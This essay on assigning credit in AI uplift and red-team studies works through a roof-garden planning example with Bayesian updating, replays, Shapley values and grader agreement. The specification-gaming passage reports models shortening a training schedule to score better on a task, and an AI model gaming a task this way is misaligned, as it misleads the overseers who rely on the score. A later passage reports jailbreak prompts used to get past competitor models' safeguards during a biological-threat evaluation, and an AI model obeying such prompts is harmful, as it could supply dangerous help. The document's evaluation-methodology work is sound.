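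The second clue is that Ben's early notes contain the method. If Ben was the source, the chance of this is about 0.7, since people don't write down everything they know. If Model A was the source, Ben must have known the method independently and written it down, which has a chance of, say, 0.2. Multiplying the odds of 4.5 by 0.2/0.7 gives 1.29, so the probability that Model A was the source falls to 0.56. A reviewer would treat a web page describing the method in the same way if Ana had opened it earlier.

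The notebook entry is compatible with Model A having supplied the step, but it lowers the probability that Model A did. Bennett explains the effect with a murder that has two equally likely suspects. One is a trained killer with ten weapons, including one gun, and the other is a jealous lover with only a gun and a knife. Each is equally likely to use any weapon they own. The trained killer could have shot the victim, but learning that the victim was shot lowers the probability of his guilt from one in two to one in six, because the lover was five times as likely to use a gun.

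Bennett also assigns probabilities to the tests, using the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's theory that a taboo has kept American leaders from using nuclear weapons. He gives the theory a prior probability of 0.40. In his hoop test, the likelihood of passing is 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.7 if it is false. Passing raises the theory's probability to 0.46, and failing lowers it to 0.18. In his smoking-gun test, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.05, so passing raises the probability to 0.73 and failing lowers it to 0.36. The smoking gun was unlikely to turn up either way, but it was four times as likely if the theory was true. The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, whose diagram Bennett reprints, plot all possible tests on a square with one likelihood on each axis. The four named tests are regions without sharp boundaries, and a clue on the diagonal, where the two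 likelihoods are equal, doesn't change the theory's probability.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think a likelihood ratio of four is too weak to count as a smoking gun. They would drop the named tests and measure each clue in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that the weights of separate clues can be added. Evidence that clearly favours one hypothesis over another should reach about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that one decibel is about the smallest change in belief that anyone can reliably quantify. Ana's chat is worth 6.5 decibels towards Model A and the notebook 5.4 decibels against it, which leaves 1.1 decibels, barely above Good's threshold.

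### When the likelihoods are guesses

None of these likelihoods came from data. A reviewer who guesses differently gets a different answer:

| The reviewer's assumption | Chat, if Model A / if Ben | Notebook, if Model A / if Ben | Probability for Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Ana often asks open questions when she already has an idea | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.34 |
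| Ana hardly ever does | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Many people know how to strap beds down | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Few people do | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 0.39 |

The result also depends on the reviewer's starting probability for Model A. With the original likelihoods, a starting probability of 0.3 would rise to 0.36, and one of 0.7 would rise to 0.75.

Defenders of the method reply that differences between starting estimates "wash out" as evidence accumulates. In Bennett's example, one person gives a 1% chance that a coin has two heads and another gives 50%. After ten heads in a row, their estimates are 91% and 99.9%. But a single step in a log seldom offers more than three or four clues, and few are as clear-cut as a coin toss. Humphreys and Jacobs also point out that researchers can disagree about the likelihoods as well as the starting estimates.

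The choice of rivals also affects the answer. Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing named alternatives, never "Model A" with "not Model A", because a clue's weight depends on the rival. In their worked example, Chile ended a tax break for the wealthy in 2005, and they argue that a public appeal to fairness forced the right-wing opposition to give way. Informants recalled that the opposition had blocked the same change several times before. This counts as 30 decibels of evidence against the theory that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, since the institutions had not changed, but only 3 against the theory that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose.

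Adding the page on Ana's phone as a third candidate changes the roof garden result. Suppose the chat and the notebook each have a likelihood of 0.2 if the page was the source, and all three candidates start equal. The final probabilities are then 0.50 for Model A, 0.39 for Ben and 0.11 for the phone. The rule also requires the hypotheses to be mutually exclusive, but Ben might have given Ana the idea and Model A the confidence to use it. Fairfield and Charman treat such a combination as a separate hypothesis. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a later reply to critics of the method, discusses both mutual exclusivity and how to handle more than two hypotheses.

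Fairfield and Charman criticise Beach and Pedersen, in *Process Tracing Methods*, for treating the content of testimony as the evidence and then estimating its accuracy separately. Here the evidence is that Ben *said* he told Ana, and how believable that is depends on which hypothesis is true. If he was the source, he would very probably say so (0.9). If Model A was, he might still say so, through wishful memory (0.3). Ana would probably credit Model A if it was the source (0.9), but she might also credit it if it wasn't (0.5), since she had just copied out its sentence. Together, the two debriefs lower the probability that Model A was the source from 0.56 to 0.44.

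#### Clues that are not independent

The wind step's wording matches Model A's reply, but this raises the probability that Model A was the source only from 0.44 to 0.51. The calculation already includes the chat, so the match has to be judged given that the reply was on Ana's screen. The probability of a match is about 0.8 if Model A was the source and more like 0.6 if the idea was Ben's, because Ana might well have copied the reply's words anyway. A reviewer could easily count the chat twice by using 0.1 instead of 0.6, which would raise the probability that Model A was the source to 0.86.

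Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each clue assuming the earlier ones are known, and to merge clues that are too closely tied to separate. Several records can also share one person's bias. If Ana credits Model A in her notebook, in the debrief and in a message to Ben, the reviewer has Ana's opinion three times. A screen recording or a well-chosen question to Ben would add more evidence than another statement from Ana.

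#### Whether to use numbers at all

Bennett reports that Beach and Pedersen consider explicit arithmetic impractical and think it gives a false sense of precision, although they favour making the Bayesian reasoning itself more explicit. Fairfield and Charman accept much of this. They say that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously and that a day or two of workshops is not enough training. Their numerical treatment of the Chilean case ran longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. They expect little gain from the arithmetic where the clues all strongly favour one explanation or are all weak.

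On that advice, only the wind step in the roof garden log clearly warrants a calculation. The growing mix has one obvious source, so calculating there would waste time. For a real plan with 18 critical steps, a reviewer might calculate three or four and justify the rest in words.

The best reason to use numbers is that they show where two reviewers disagree. Suppose one reviewer gives Model A a probability of 0.56 and the other gives it 0.34, and their figures differ only in how likely Ana was to ask her open question if Ben had already told her about the straps. The first reviewer thinks 0.2 and the second thinks 0.5. The log has some evidence of Ana's habits. At 12:50 she wrote down lettuce as a possible crop, and at 14:05 she asked Model A which crops to grow, apparently without mentioning lettuce. This is only one instance, but it suggests that 0.2 is too low, which makes Ben the likelier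 source.

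## Testing whether the source was needed, and sharing credit among several

Ana's growing mix almost certainly came from Model A. She asked for something lighter, got a recipe, and put it in the plan nine minutes later. But the log cannot show whether Model A was necessary, meaning that she would not have found a workable mix without it.

A reviewer can still gather evidence in two ways. In an availability check, the reviewer looks for the credited content in sources that every arm could use. In a replay, the reviewer reruns a logged prompt or search, on the same or another system, and sees what it returns. For both, the reviewer needs to state the alternative, which in Ana's case would be web search, the load calculator and Ben.

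Evaluators have the same difficulty estimating how likely an attack is to succeed without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that estimates for hacking can be corrected against breach reports and similar counts, but the baseline for biological attacks is "fundamentally counterfactual" and rests on expert judgement because there are no outcomes to check it against. A single step is easier to test because other people can attempt something as small as choosing a growing mix.

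### Looking for the same content in open sources

Ana's recipe was three parts expanded clay to one part compost, 12 centimetres deep, but the rule for completing the step requires only a mix that is light enough and that vegetables will grow in. Searching for the exact recipe helps to explain where Model A's answer came from. To judge whether Ana needed Model A, the reviewer should search for any mix that satisfies the rule. If the exact recipe is nowhere online but a dozen sites recommend other suitable mixes, the step didn't depend on the model's version.

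A page should count only if the comparison arm could have opened it on the day of the session. A paywalled journal article doesn't help people without a subscription, and a page published a month later may contain a model's output.

The harder problem is that the reviewer already knows the answer, and so knows what to search for. Anyone who types "expanded clay compost ratio" will probably find a recipe in a minute. But Ana, who wrote "No idea about weight" in her notes before the session, might have typed "light soil for roof" and ended up on a page about lawn care.

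"It is online somewhere" is therefore a much weaker claim than "this team would have found it in time". Ana would have had to think of looking, choose words that led to the right page, understand it, trust it over pages that disagreed, and still have time for the other steps. *No More, No Less* (2026), a paper about restricting what a model will do for each user, accepts that dangerous information exists elsewhere and says the main risk is a model's ability to explain it to anyone, step by step. So a reviewer who finds a matching page should also ask whether a novice could have followed it.

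For a fairer check, the researchers recruit new people like the participants, give them the question and a time limit but no model, and count how many find something that completes the step. Suppose 14 out of 20 find a workable mix within half an hour. That is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The result is rough, but it is far better evidence than the reviewer's own search.

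This test probably still overstates what Ana would have managed. The searchers have one step to work on, while Ana had several, and they know there is a question to answer. Knowing this makes little difference for the growing mix, because the task sheet gave the roof's load limit, but thinking of the wind problem may be harder than solving it. Researchers can reduce both effects by giving the searchers the whole task, though that comes close to running another arm of the study.

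RAND compared model outputs with public pages in its 2024 study of attack plans. Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one, since the answer may be in a library book or on a forum in another language. The report should say who searched, for how long and with which queries. If the plan is harmful, copying out the pages could gather in one file the material that the study was meant to keep out of circulation, so it is safer to record only that a page met the rule and how long it took to find.

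### Running the prompt again

What a replay can show depends on where the reviewer runs it.

| System | What a matching reply suggests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The original reply was no fluke | The provider may have changed the model |
| An older model | The step did not need the newer one | The older model may refuse to answer |
| An openly downloadable model | Blocking the answer in one company's product would leave another way to get it | The set-up may favour one of the models |
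| A search engine | The step may not have needed a model at all | A chat prompt makes a poor search query |

One replay is not enough, because a model's replies vary from run to run. If 6 of 10 runs on an older model produce a workable mix, its true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If none of the 10 do, the rate could still be as high as one in four, and it takes about 30 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to one in ten. The reviewer should also run the prompt repeatedly on the original model, because Ana may have been lucky. If Model A gives a workable mix only three times in ten, comparing her one good reply with ten ordinary replies from an older model would make Model A look better than it is.

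Replays have to happen soon after the session, while the same version of the model is still available. The log should include the model's settings and any standing instructions the provider adds, because both can change the answer. Researchers can store an openly downloadable model and run it years later, which is a good reason to include one in every set of replays.

The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes running a whole task, training an image classifier as fast as possible, on several models. Claude Fable introduced new ideas, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 made mostly marginal improvements. Most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule, and every run of both models shortened it by a similar amount. This consistency is more convincing than a single failure would be.

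Differences in set-up can make a comparison between models misleading, depending on which models they favour. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how the company's two downloadable models and several competitors answered long questions about biological threats. OpenAI's models could browse the web, and some had extra training to bring out dangerous abilities. The competitors Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 had neither advantage, yet all the models seemed able to bring together information on all five stages that OpenAI tested. The competitors' handicap strengthens the claim that other models could also supply the information. If they had done worse, nobody could have said whether the models or the settings were responsible.

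OpenAI also had to use jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get round a model's safeguards, to stop those three competitors from refusing. A reviewer who doesn't use such prompts should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that refuses may well know the answer.

Replaying a chat prompt in a search engine is usually an unfair test. People typically give search engines a few keywords, as *Web search in Latin America* (2026) notes, while language models can take a long question and split it into several searches. Pasting in Ana's whole prompt would therefore tell the reviewer little. Queries that people in the internet-only arm typed for the same step would be a better test. The reviewer could also rerun the two searches that Model B made for Ben, but choosing good queries was part of the help the model gave.

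#### When prompts depend on earlier answers

Ana asked for a *lighter* mix because the load calculator had given her 340 kilograms per square metre, and she had used the calculator because Model A suggested it. Her prompt would make little sense if sent to an older model by itself, but sending the earlier conversation with it would also pass on Model A's advice.

Replaying each question with its logged history can overstate how well an older model would have done. Suppose a step takes three questions, each building on the last, and the older model answers each one usefully 70% of the time when the earlier answers were good. Replaying the questions with their logged history gives 70% for each. Starting from the beginning, the chance of three useful answers in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, about 34%. A real person could ask again after a bad answer, so the true figure is probably in between.

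*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) presents a machine learning method for estimating how much each action contributed to the outcome when a software agent learns from rewards. The method replaces some of the agent's actions and samples how the run might then have gone, in circumstances consistent with what was observed. A full replay would require doing the same with the roof garden, but a reviewer cannot return Ana to her state at 13:20.

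New participants can stand in for Ana. Each gets a copy of the plan, the notes and the chats as they were at 13:20, and is randomly assigned to continue with or without Model A. This is a small trial that starts partway through the work, so it is worth running only for a very important step. Unlike a replay, it tests whether people would use Model A's answer. Ana, for example, left out the tomatoes that Model A suggested for the roof garden.

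### When sources overlap

Courts often decide whether an act caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened without the act. Halpern, in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. The test works well when a step has one possible source but fails when there are two.

Suppose Ana had read about the straps in Model A's reply at the same moment Ben typed the same advice into the text channel. The plan would still include the wind step if only one of these sources were removed, so neither gets credit under the but-for test. Yet if both were removed, the plan would lack the step and the beds would blow off the roof. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

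In pre-emption, two sources would each have been enough, but only one produces the result. Halpern gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so intuitively she is the cause, but the bottle would have broken without her because Billy's rock was right behind.

The wind step may be a case of this. Ben had the method in his notebook at 12:50. Suppose he said nothing about it during the break, Ana got it from Model A at 15:02, and Ben would otherwise have noticed the gap before the session ended. Then Model A supplied the step, but the team would have had it without Model A.

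Halpern's solution is to ask whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause "under certain contingencies". *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a later version of his definition, in which the investigator holds chosen facts as they actually were and removes the suspected cause. In this version of events, Ben had not told Ana about the straps by 15:06. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Model A's reply, version 5 of the plan has no wind step, so Model A caused the step to appear. If both sources did deliver the method at once, the investigator has to remove them together and treat the pair as the cause.

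The but-for test can mislead a regulator in the same way. Suppose two companies each have a model that could supply a critical step. Each runs an honest trial in which the comparison group has the other company's model, and each finds no uplift. Both reports reassure the regulator, although taking both models away might have stopped most teams. Someone still has to test that by running a trial in which the comparison group has neither model.

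Sources that work only together create the opposite problem. Suppose Ana would never have thought of the load calculator without Model A, and Model A could not have worked out the weight without the calculator. The weight step then fails if either is missing, so the but-for test gives each full credit, for a total of 200%.

For the watering step, Model B ran two searches, opened a gardening charity's guide and told Ben to use a drip line on a timer. The guide supplied the content, and Model B found and shortened it. To see whether Ben needed the model, the reviewer can check how easily people find the guide themselves. To see whether Model B needed the guide, the reviewer can replay Ben's prompt with the model's search turned off. If Model B still recommends the drip line, either the model or the guide could have supplied the advice. The source is harder to trace for Model A, which has no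 web access. It may have learned a recipe from a web page during training, but nothing in the log would connect the two.

Model A got the crops wrong, and Ana replaced its suggestions after finding a planting calendar. The calendar deserves credit for the harvest dates, and Ana deserves credit for checking. A tally of the steps that models supplied would omit Model A, although a less careful participant would have copied its answer and failed the step. Reviewers should record both the steps that sources supplied and the errors that participants caught. They should also ask in the debrief what prompted the check, since a doubtful answer can lead someone to look for a better one.

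### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

Some readers will want a number for each source. The best-known method is one the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. It adds the sources one at a time and credits each with the improvement it makes to the result. Because the order affects the credit, the method averages each source's credit over every possible order.

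Take a step that a team completes with these probabilities:

| What the team has | Overlapping sources | Sources that work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model nor search | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model alone | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Search alone | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the column for overlapping sources, the model raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 if it is added first, a gain of 0.3. If search is added first, the model raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.5, a gain of 0.1. The model's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.2. Search also gets 0.2. Together they account for the full gain of 0.4 over the team's unaided chance of 0.1.

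With more than two sources, the credit for source i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of sources, S runs over every group of sources that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the chance of success with that group. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two sources it is always one half.

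Shapley showed that only this rule meets four conditions, which *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) restates. The rule gives out all the credit, gives none to a source that never adds anything, and gives equal credit to two sources that always add the same amount. The fourth condition, additivity, is that the credit for two results combined equals the sum of the credits for each. Doron-Arad and Mossel find additivity harder to defend than the other three because the results may depend on each other, and the steps of a plan often do.

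The model in the example is worth 0.3 to someone with no other help and 0.1 to someone who already has a search engine. For a developer whose safety threshold counts only help beyond public sources, 0.1 is the relevant figure. The third figure, 0.2, is the average of these two situations, so it doesn't describe any team's actual position.

The Shapley value is a poor guide to what a developer should block. In the other column, the model adds nothing by itself and 0.4 once the team has search, so its Shapley value is again 0.2. But blocking the model there would cut the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.1, compared with a cut from 0.5 to 0.4 when the sources overlap. Anyone who reports a Shapley value should also report the four probabilities.

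#### Credit for routes nobody took

In 1735, Euler used Newton's identities to prove that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. A later, simple geometric proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether credit should go only to those whose work was used, such as Newton, or also to those who offered another way to the same result, such as Pythagoras. They prove that any rule meeting Shapley's four conditions must ignore the alternatives that were not used.

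This seems to clash with the example above, which depends on what would have happened with other sources. But Doron-Arad and Mossel point out that counterfactuals can still be used to define the game. The reviewer has to decide which result the sources are getting credit for. If it is supplying the wind step as Ana wrote it, and she got it from Model A, then Ben gets nothing. If it is a completed wind step by any route, and either source would have been enough, then Ben and Model A are substitutes and get half the credit each.

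Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that fair credit can reward the wrong choice. Suppose an engineer can write a feature badly alone, producing something worth 0.1, or use a colleague's library to produce something worth 1, with all the value coming from the library. Under Shapley's rule, the engineer gets 0.1 for the bad version and nothing for the good one. A red-team study that paid participants for their own ideas would give them a similar reason to avoid the model or hide their use of it, so it should pay for completed steps instead.

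A rule can avoid this problem if it gives up both additivity and a weaker condition that Doron-Arad and Mossel call submodularity. One such rule splits the credit equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare the general approach to a list of citations, which acknowledges earlier work without weighting it. For most steps in a plan, such a list is also the most honest record, because the numbers needed to weight the sources don't exist.

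### Why one arm's logs cannot supply the numbers

Logs from teams that had both a model and search help to estimate one of the four probabilities, the 0.5 chance of success with both. A typical trial adds an internet-only arm, which gives the 0.4 chance of success with search alone. The difference between the two is what the model adds to search, but calculating the model's Shapley value also requires the chances of success with the model alone and with neither.

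Teams in the combined arm that never searched can't serve as a model-only group, because they chose not to search. Some will have skipped searching because the model's answers were already good, which would make the model look stronger than it is. Others may have run out of time, which would make it look weaker. The study therefore has to assign teams at random to four arms that differ in which sources teams can use.

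The missing numbers can't be worked out from the others, either. *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of how models answer questions people really ask, found that turning on a model's search tool did not consistently make its answers more reliable. A model and a search engine that each do well alone may do no better together, so the combination has to be tested.

A four-arm trial needs nearly 400 teams in each arm, or more than 1,500 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.4 and 0.5. Amazon's study, which is large for this field, had 527 people. Some participants will also refuse the arms without AI, as some developers did in METR's second trial.

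Even exact success rates would only put limits on the share of successful teams that needed the model. Suppose 50% of teams succeed with the model and search, and 40% succeed with search alone. If the model never causes a team to fail, then 10 of every 50 successful teams, or 20%, needed it. If the model also causes some teams to fail that would have succeeded with search alone, it must have helped more teams succeed to produce the same rates, and the share that needed it could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Tests of individual steps can narrow that range.

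When a reviewer reads a log and writes "model 50%, search 50%", the figures may describe the share of the text or the share of the details that came from each source. They are not Shapley values, and the reviewer should state in the report what they counted.

### The person's own share

Participants contribute to the plan alongside models and search engines, but their share is hard to see in the finished version. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) observes that an AI system can influence goals and intermediate judgements through its suggestions and clarifying questions. At 13:06 Model A told Ana to start by working out the weight of the wet beds. That instruction isn't in the plan, but it set the order of her work for the first half hour.

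In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of influence in 638 logs of people working with AI. They broke each goal into checkable requirements and traced who introduced or shaped each one. The models made only 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped goals, but a substantially larger share of the concrete, lower-level requirements. After seeing an analysis of this kind, people changed their ratings of who had contributed what by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. A red-team participant who says "the plan was mine" may be right about its direction but wrong about most of its details, which matter a great deal in a plan that can fail at 18 separate points.

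Tracing who introduced an idea doesn't show what the participant added. To measure that, the Shapley calculation can include the participant as a third source, next to the model and search. This requires measuring how well the model does with nobody using it. In the overlapping example, a participant with both the model and search succeeds half the time. If the model never completes the step by itself, even with search, the participant's share of that 0.5 is 0.33. If the model completes it 30% of the time alone and 40% of the time with search, the participant's share drops to 0.15, even though the participant's work is the same in both cases.

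METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had a model, nobody had to be persuaded to work without one.

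The 1.8 measures the effect of switching models when a person is using the model in both cases. It could come from better ideas in Fable 5, faster execution of the participants' own ideas, or participants needing less time to check its work. Separating these explanations requires runs in which each model works on the script alone, and a record of who first proposed each change that made the script faster. A fixed task suits both, because a model can attempt it as often as the budget allows and every attempt has the same measure of success. In a red-team study, the same runs would show whether the participants were improving on the model's plan, since some models now score higher alone than the people who use them.

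Where nobody can run the comparison, a log can still put an upper bound on how many steps needed the source. METR's page of research *Notes* lists a February 2026 analysis by Amy Deng, who used 5,305 transcripts of METR's staff working with Claude Code to put an upper bound on how much coding agents speed people up. An upper bound is reasonable because the transcripts contain the work people did with the agent, and somebody has to estimate how long it would have taken without it, including work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. A reviewer can use a red-team log in the same way. If Model A supplied two of the roof garden's five steps, at most two needed Model A to supply their content, and the availability and replay tests can only lower that number. The limit doesn't cover steps that the model influenced without supplying, such as the weight calculation that Ana did because Model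 A had told her where to start.

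## How far expert graders agree on credit

Every test so far ends with a person's judgement. In Ana and Ben's log, reading one open question differently was enough to move credit for the wind step from Model A to Ben. A study that reports how many steps a model supplied should therefore also report how often a second grader agrees.

Expert graders who agree on a finished plan's score may still disagree about which model, search or tool supplied each step. A study's credit assignments may therefore be unreliable even if its scoring is reliable.

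### How RAND's adjudicators scored plans

In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 small teams each wrote a plan for a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and each judged feasibility only in their own field.

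The specialists used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, hear each other's reasons and then estimate again. They sent in scores before a two-day meeting. For each plan, the person who gave the lowest score explained it first, then the person who gave the highest, and the rest added anything those two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score.

The adjudicators generally agreed on most plans before they met, and Mouton, Lucas and Guest suggest that future panels could work remotely and discuss only the large discrepancies. Yet scores fell by more than 0.5 points on average during formal adjudication, over twice the 0.22-point gap between the teams with a model and those without. The discussion may have exposed flaws that people had missed, or hearing from the lowest scorer first may have led the others to lower their scores. If the adjudicators marked both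 groups down equally, the gap between them is unaffected. But one team finished late, and four specialists scored its plan without the formal discussion. That plan had the highest score of the 15, at 5.24, and a drop of half a point would have put it second.

The RAND report gives no statistic for agreement among its eight adjudicators and does not say whether they knew which teams had access to a model. Two of the adjudicators worked for RAND and two for the firm Gryphon Scientific. These organisations also supplied all 45 red teamers, so some adjudicators may have been marking colleagues' plans.

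Mouton, Lucas and Guest also point out that two plans can both score 4 for very different reasons, which anyone assigning credit needs to know. RAND's staff assigned some credit when they read the chat logs. For example, they attributed the biology in the top-scoring plan to careful reading of published papers. They do not report whether a second reader of the same log agreed. Published uplift studies generally seem to lack a figure for such agreement. The best substitute comes from medicine, where researchers have measured agreement about the causes of single cases for decades.

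### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two graders read the same logs and label 50 steps, deciding for each whether a model or something else supplied it.

| | Grader 2: model | Grader 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: model** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Grader 1: other** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Percentage agreement is the share of steps on which the labels match, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. But two people who labelled steps at random would also match on some of them. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for this:

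κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Grader 1 says "model" for 50% of the steps and Grader 2 for 60%. By chance, both would say "model" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the steps and "other" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so Pe is 0.5. Kappa is (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), which here is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common guide labels values of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 good.

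With only 50 steps, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa is roughly 0.15 to 0.65. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018), a hospital committee judged the likely cause of each of nine harmful events twice. Its verdicts matched for seven, giving a kappa of 0.5 with an interval from 0 to 1. A team that traces the five steps of one plan will not get a more precise estimate, so researchers need to pool steps from many plans before calculating kappa.

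Kappa drops when one label is rare. Suppose both graders say "model" for 2 steps and "other" for 40, and they disagree on the remaining 8, with each saying "model" for 4 of them. Agreement is 84%, but kappa is only 0.24, because two people who nearly always say "other" will match most of the time by chance. It helps to report agreement separately for each label. In this example it is 33% for "model" and 91% for "other", so the graders agree far less about which steps the model supplied than about which it didn't. *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients* (2024), a Dutch study of hospital records, reports 63% agreement among its reviewers on verdicts that care had harmed the patient and 75% on verdicts that it had not.

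Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

The observed disagreement, Do, is 0.3 for the first 50 steps. The expected disagreement, De, is 0.5, which is how often the graders would disagree if all 100 labels were shuffled and reassigned at random. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4, the same as kappa. Unlike kappa, alpha also works with three or more graders, and when each grader has read only some of the logs.

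Graders who give scores instead of labels need the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the plans:

ICC = V(plans) / [V(plans) + V(graders) + V(error)]

V(graders) is the variance due to some graders being harsher than others, and V(error) is the remaining variance. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 3, the ICC is 0.5. A low ICC can mean that the graders were careless or that the plans were much alike. RAND's plans all scored in the lower two-thirds of the scale, so even small disagreements would have reduced the ICC.

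When a step has several sources, graders who have to pick one will disagree needlessly. It is simpler to ask a yes-or-no question about each source (did Model A contribute to this step? did Ben?) and report a kappa for each.

### Judging whether a death was preventable

Asking whether a team needed the model is much like asking whether a patient who died in hospital would have lived with better care, because both questions are about something that didn't happen. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study in which doctors read the records of 111 patients who had died at seven American veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. The doctors did not all agree.

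The estimate also depended on the question, falling to only 0.5% when Hayward and Hofer asked how many patients would have lived another three months. Judgments of necessity in a red-team study can shift in the same way. Graders need exact wording, because one set of logs will produce very different counts depending on whether the question is "Could the team have found this step by searching?", "Would it probably have found it?" or "Would it have found it and still finished the plan on time?"

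A critic in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation newsletter (APSF, 2001) called the 0.5% figure irrelevant to safety, because the purpose of studying accidents is to find and fix the causes of errors. Developers who trace steps to decide what to block could say the same about the percentage of steps a model supplied. They can act on one well-documented case, but they still need graders to agree on that case.

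Agreement of that kind is hard to get. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that the kappa for a single review of whether a death was preventable ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. They calculated that with a kappa of 0.35, between 8 and 17 people would have to review each case before anyone could rely on the result for a high-stakes decision. These numbers fit the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k reviews:

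R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If one review has a reliability of 0.35, eight reviews together have a reliability of about 0.8, and seventeen reach 0.9. Tracing the critical-failure gates in Anthropic's April trial needs 594 judgements, which would become 4,752 with eight reviewers for each.

Averaged ratings can look more reliable than they are. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017), doctors rated how preventable each death was from 0 to 100, with four doctors per case. The reliability of one doctor's rating was 0.14. The study reports 0.68 for the average of four, but the formula above predicts only 0.39. Four in five ratings were zero, so a few high ratings account for most of the variation.

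Reviewers do better with simpler questions. The committee that judged the nine causes was good at deciding whether a harmful event had occurred but only fair at deciding whether anyone could have prevented it. *Peer review of the quality of care* compared doctors' and nurse practitioners' judgements of patients' outcomes with their judgements of how well staff had managed the care. Five outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but no management measure did. Graders in a red-team study judge an outcome when they score a plan and the process that led to it when they assign credit.

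### Judging whether a drug caused a reaction

Judging whether a drug caused a patient's rash is closer to judging whether a source supplied a step. The drug is one of several possible causes, the order of events matters, and the patient's illness might have caused the same rash.

In *Inter-expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, Arimone, Miremont-Salamé and colleagues (2007) asked five senior experts to estimate the probability that a drug was responsible in each of 31 cases. They sorted the estimates into seven levels, from "ruled out" to "certain", and the kappa was 0.05, barely better than chance. The test is harsh because estimates of 0.25 and 0.26 fall into different levels and count as a full disagreement. But an earlier exercise with 150 cases had a kappa of only 0.20. Its experts agreed moderately at the ends of the scale and hardly at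 all in the middle, where the evidence was weakest.

The experts in the 2007 study agreed much better on the narrower question of whether there was hard physical evidence, such as a toxic level of the drug in the blood, with a kappa of 0.64. For the other criteria, kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. Arimone and colleagues recommend giving less weight to criteria on which experts tend to disagree.

The best-known attempt to improve agreement with a questionnaire is the Naranjo scale. An assessor scores ten questions about a suspected drug reaction, for example adding two points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug and subtracting one if it began before. The total places the case in one of four categories, from "doubtful" to "definite". Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, tested the scale with two physicians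 and four pharmacists on 63 cases from medical journals. Using only the usual definitions of the categories, pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of the cases, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later they rated the same cases with the scale, and pairs agreed on 83% to 92%, with kappas of 0.69 to 0.86.

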